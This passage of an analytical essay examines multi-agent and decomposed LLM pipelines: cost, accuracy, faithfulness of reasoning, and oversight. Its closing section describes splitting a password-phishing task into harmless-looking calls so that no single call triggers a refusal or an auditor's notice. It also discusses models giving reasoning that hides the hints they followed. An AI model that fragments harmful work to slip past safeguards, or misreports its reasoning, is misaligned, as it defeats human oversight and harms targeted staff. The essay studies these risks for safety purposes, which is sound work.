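Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, has the same gap. In this system, a lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, it scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. For instance, when asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one thing after another and failed.

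Agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic acknowledges that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both splitting the work and using more tokens.

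But a single agent can't always spend the same amount, because its context fills up and it has to search in sequence. Several complete runs would avoid the context limit, but each would have to cover all the companies again. Splitting may be the only practical way to spend that much on such a question.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. The tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but the total, which the customer pays for, kept rising with every agent added.

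### Do better models make pipelines unnecessary?

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, used to wonder why anyone would run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt to a frontier model usually gave a useful result. Anthropic's account changed his mind, but the question matters more now that models have improved. The case against hand-built pipelines depends on several claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

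For most questions that fit in one prompt, a strong model seems to take the small steps itself, inside a single response. Tran and Kiela's results support this, as do the tests of the decomposition tax, where single calls beat even re-grounded chains. On long tasks, though, small error rates still add up, and in Anchan and Sen's ledger test the fresh agents beat the single agent with the same thinking budget per step. Better models raise the task length at which splitting starts to help, but some tasks will still be longer than that unless errors disappear.

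Another claim is that pipelines help less as the single call gets better, and some tests with stronger models fit this. *WybeCoder* (2026) compares ways of writing programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Splitting the work into subgoals did better than one agent working in sequence with Gemini 3, but worse with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram et al., 2026) provides the best counterexample. It introduces a benchmark that requires multi-step planning, tracking changing information and looking things up in long texts. The paper compares self-consistency with teams designed by software and with a split designed by experts.

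| Model | Self-consistency | Expert-designed split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% |

The expert design cost about as much as self-consistency, so the 39.5-point gain on GPT-5 can't come from extra spending. GPT-5 gained more than GPT-4o, even though it was already above the 45% threshold from the agent-scaling study. GPT-4o gained less because it kept making calculation and lookup errors in every arrangement. This is the clearest case of a hand-built split beating self-consistency at equal cost on a strong model, but the benchmark was designed to require the abilities that splitting helps with.

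The same experiment gives some evidence against the claim that models can now do the splitting themselves. The software-designed teams rarely beat self-consistency, and their best gain on GPT-5 was 6 points for 1.9 times the cost. In the other tests, according to Anchan and Sen's summary, self-consistency also beat these frameworks almost everywhere, often for less than a tenth of the price. Anthropic's early lead agents also delegated poorly, starting as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The prompt now includes rules, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact. Models have improved a lot since then, so newer ones may delegate better.

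Another objection is that the money would be better spent on a stronger model. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 9 of 30 hacking exercises and GPT-5 solved 19. Adding a planner and an evaluator to GPT-5 left the number at 19. MAKER is a counterexample because it succeeded with a cheap model and voting, but that model could already do nearly every step.

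Splitting can save time and money even when it does not improve accuracy. Anthropic cut research time on complex questions by up to 90% by running three to five subagents in parallel, each running several searches at once. In the hacking exercises, the version with a planner and an evaluator averaged 24.1 steps instead of 31.6 and was the cheapest GPT-5 design. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) reports that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as the team, probably because it carried the instructions for every role at once. With reasoning models, the single agent was slightly more accurate, but a business that asks thousands of such questions a day might accept the team's lower accuracy to use about a quarter of the tokens.

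### The missing test

None of these comparisons covers a complete pipeline like the one for sorting, with repeated attempts and a score or vote at each step. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an equal-cost test of such a pipeline on a current frontier model, or of current models that plan and delegate by themselves. Jwalapuram and colleagues come closest, but they used GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken, and a split tailored to one benchmark.

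A good test would spend the same amount on one call at the highest reasoning effort, on a vote over whole attempts, and on the pipeline. It should cover several budgets and task lengths, since the evidence so far suggests that single calls do better on short tasks and splitting does better on some long ones. It should also measure waiting time separately, because a pipeline could be less accurate per dollar and still finish ten times sooner.

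## What separate steps offer to someone checking the work

Apart from its effects on accuracy, cost and speed, a pipeline provides a record of what each call received and returned. A single call to a reasoning model may show little more than the answer. AI safety researchers took an interest in splitting tasks because they expected AI systems to take on work too complex for any person to judge as a whole, and separate steps would give people smaller pieces to check.

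### Building supervision out of small steps

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training a model on tasks that no person can do or judge well, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person gets several copies of the current model as assistants. The person asks one copy which design would be more useful, another which would cost more and another what could go wrong, then weighs the answers. The model then learns to give the team's answer in one step. The person next works with copies of the improved model, which can handle harder sub-questions, and the cycle repeats.

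On five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, models trained with iterated amplification learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program did the person's part, so the tests don't show whether people can split real tasks well. The finished model also answers without the split and may use a completely different method. Iterated amplification therefore uses small steps to supervise training, whereas a pipeline leaves them for the user to read.

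Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can work this way. Its *Factored Cognition* defines the idea as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, which lets people supervise the steps as well as the result. The design Ought presented in 2018 gives each participant one question and perhaps 15 minutes, and lets them pass sub-questions to others. No one builds up private knowledge of the whole problem, so participants have to write down whatever they contribute to each other's work. Any bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, though Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour.

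Ought (2020) tested a version of this on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and rated how likely it was to hold, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. With the best settings, Ought accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. However, it chose those settings after seeing the data, and with another choice about 40% of the accepted claims were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

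One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the sub-claims, which is the human equivalent of a faulty merge.

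### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

Checking steps helps only if the answer depends on them. Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a chain of thought can be unfaithful. For example, a model may follow a hint in the prompt and then write a justification that doesn't mention the hint.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question helps in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. One method has the model write and answer sub-questions in a single call. The other, factored decomposition, uses a separate call to answer each sub-question and a final call to combine the answers. For example, if the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore, one call gives the year The Shins formed (1996) and another gives the year Paramore formed (2004).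 Neither call includes the original question.

They used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They tested faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning or the prompt:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. A model that relies on its reasoning should need most of it to reach the same answer.
- They planted a mistake in one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed.
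- They added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell. The written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion.
- They arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A, and measured the change in accuracy on questions with a different answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
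|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher is more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Separate calls did best on every test of faithfulness, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gain in the last row to noise. But separate calls were 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. A prompt with examples but no written reasoning scored 79.7%, so separate calls kept only about a third of chain of thought's gain over that prompt. Sub-questions in one call had mixed results compared with chain of thought. Planted mistakes changed more answers, but the user's suggestion lowered accuracy more.

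The planted-mistake test suggests both a benefit and a risk, because an answer that changes with the steps is easier to audit but also easier to spoil with one bad step. Separate calls have a clearer benefit in the test with the user's suggestion, because a call that never sees the suggestion cannot follow it. The remaining 9.2-point loss probably comes from the calls that write the sub-questions and combine the answers, which both see the original question.

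### Later tests

The model in that experiment is obsolete, and today's models reason before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that such models are generally more faithful than those that answer immediately, but still give misleading reasoning on ordinary prompts. According to evidence cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mention a hint they relied on less than 20% of the time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an unmentioned hint can still influence the answer through the written reasoning, so counting mentions may exaggerate the problem. A checker doesn't need the model's reasoning to establish what an isolated call was given, because the program that sent the prompt has a copy of it.

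In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested factored decomposition again on three open models with 9 to 27 billion parameters. They used questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes, and measured how closely the facts that influenced its answers matched the ones it credited in its explanations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. Separate calls raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.83, 0.73 to 0.78 and 0.62 to 0.72 on the three models, but with 100 questions, these gains are well within the margin of error.

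On the one model for which Luo and colleagues report the count in detail, separate calls did not reduce the number of influential facts that the explanations left out. They point out that the model still sees the whole question when it writes the sub-questions. If a question about two job candidates mentions their sex, that can affect which sub-questions the model writes, even if no later call includes it.

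One remedy is to ask for an answer with an explanation, delete every fact the explanation does not credit, and ask again in a fresh call. This cut the number of hidden influences on one model from 12 to 6. It did not help in the same way on the smallest model, whose explanations credited different facts from one run to the next. The method also depends on another model to judge which facts an explanation credits.

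### Disagreement as a warning sign

Splitting a question can also expose an unreliable answer if a program compares the answer reached through the steps with the answer to the undivided question. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, where nine models answered 1,433 questions from memory, each requiring several facts. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The split version asks for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of these. People checked every split, so a bad split cannot explain a wrong answer.

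Splitting helped weaker models a lot. On the Bamboogle benchmark, Qwen2.5 72B got 31.7% of the questions right when asked directly and 61.0% with one call per sub-question. Splitting did little for the strongest models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, along with three ways of deciding when it should say "I don't know" instead of giving its direct answer. One abstains if the model, when asked, says it is unsure, another abstains if the direct and split answers disagree, and the last abstains if either happens. Each score averages the share of wrong answers a test catches and the share of right answers it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

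| Benchmark | Right, asked directly | Right, one call per sub-question | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.6% | 87.0% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 82.2% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 70.7% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| FRAMES | 72.4% | 65.9% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 61.9% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 46.1% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

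Splitting lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, but disagreement between its direct and split answers was a better warning of error than the model's own uncertainty on every benchmark except CRAG. Asking about each fact separately cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Madhwal and colleagues classified cases where the strongest models' direct and split answers disagreed, and found that both answers were wrong in 67% of them. Abstaining is therefore safer than switching to the split answer.

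On MuSiQue, the published scores imply that the warning would flag about 60% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers and about 24% of its right ones. If the model withheld the flagged answers, it would answer about 59 of every 100 questions and get 69% of those right, compared with 54% if it answered all of them. The warning does not trigger if the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

Averaged over the models, the method used 6.4 calls and 5.9 times as many tokens as a direct answer, while asking "Are you sure?" used only 1.3 times as many. For simple lookups, asking "Are you sure?" may be enough. The paper's F1 scores, which combine how many errors a method catches with how often its warnings are right, also make the method look better than it is on weak models. Qwen3 8B got only 12% of the Bamboogle questions right, so a program that always abstained would score about 0.93, the same as the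 better of the two disagreement tests.

### The safety argument for very small steps

Meyerson and colleagues, who built the million-step MAKER system, argue that splitting work into tiny steps could make AI safer. Each call gets only the information it needs for one narrow job, which makes it easier to confine and audit. Separate calls have less opportunity to collude. Small models can do most of the work, which avoids some of the risks of powerful ones. They also suggest this would lower the chance of accidentally creating a sentient system.

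A call that never receives a customer's address cannot leak it, and a program can enforce that limit however the model behaves. But calls with less context are less accurate, and the more of the original context a designer gives back to recover accuracy, the weaker this protection becomes.

Seeing only part of a task can also hide a harmful purpose. Suppose someone uses a pipeline to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. One call lists the staff from the company's website, another writes a reminder about an expiring account, and another designs a sign-in page. A model that saw the whole request might refuse it, but each part looks like ordinary office work. Someone who audits one call at a time also sees only one part at a time, much like Ought's judges.

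In a pipeline where a model plans the work, the splitting and merging calls have far more influence than the rest, because the split decides what every other call is told and the final merge decides what the user reads. No model had that influence in the million-step run, because people wrote the strategy in advance. Splitting and merging are also the hardest jobs for a small model. If a designer uses a powerful model for them and small models for everything else, the model with the most potential for harm also has the most control. A person should therefore read the split and the final merge in full and compare them with the original request.

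Separate calls can also fail together without communicating. A harmful tendency from training could appear in every copy of a model, just as the same wrong answer often does, and voting would then confirm it.

Finally, someone has to read the record, which can take a long time. At one minute per step, reading MAKER's 1,048,575 moves would take about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, without counting the extra votes. A program can check moves in a puzzle, but for most work the alternative to a human reader is a model grader, with the weaknesses that such graders have shown. Reading 1,000 of MAKER's steps at random would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 1% of all steps, but would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one particular bad step. Checking the steps where attempts disagreed is a better way to find accidental errors, but it would miss a fault shared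 by every copy of the model, because the copies would not disagree.
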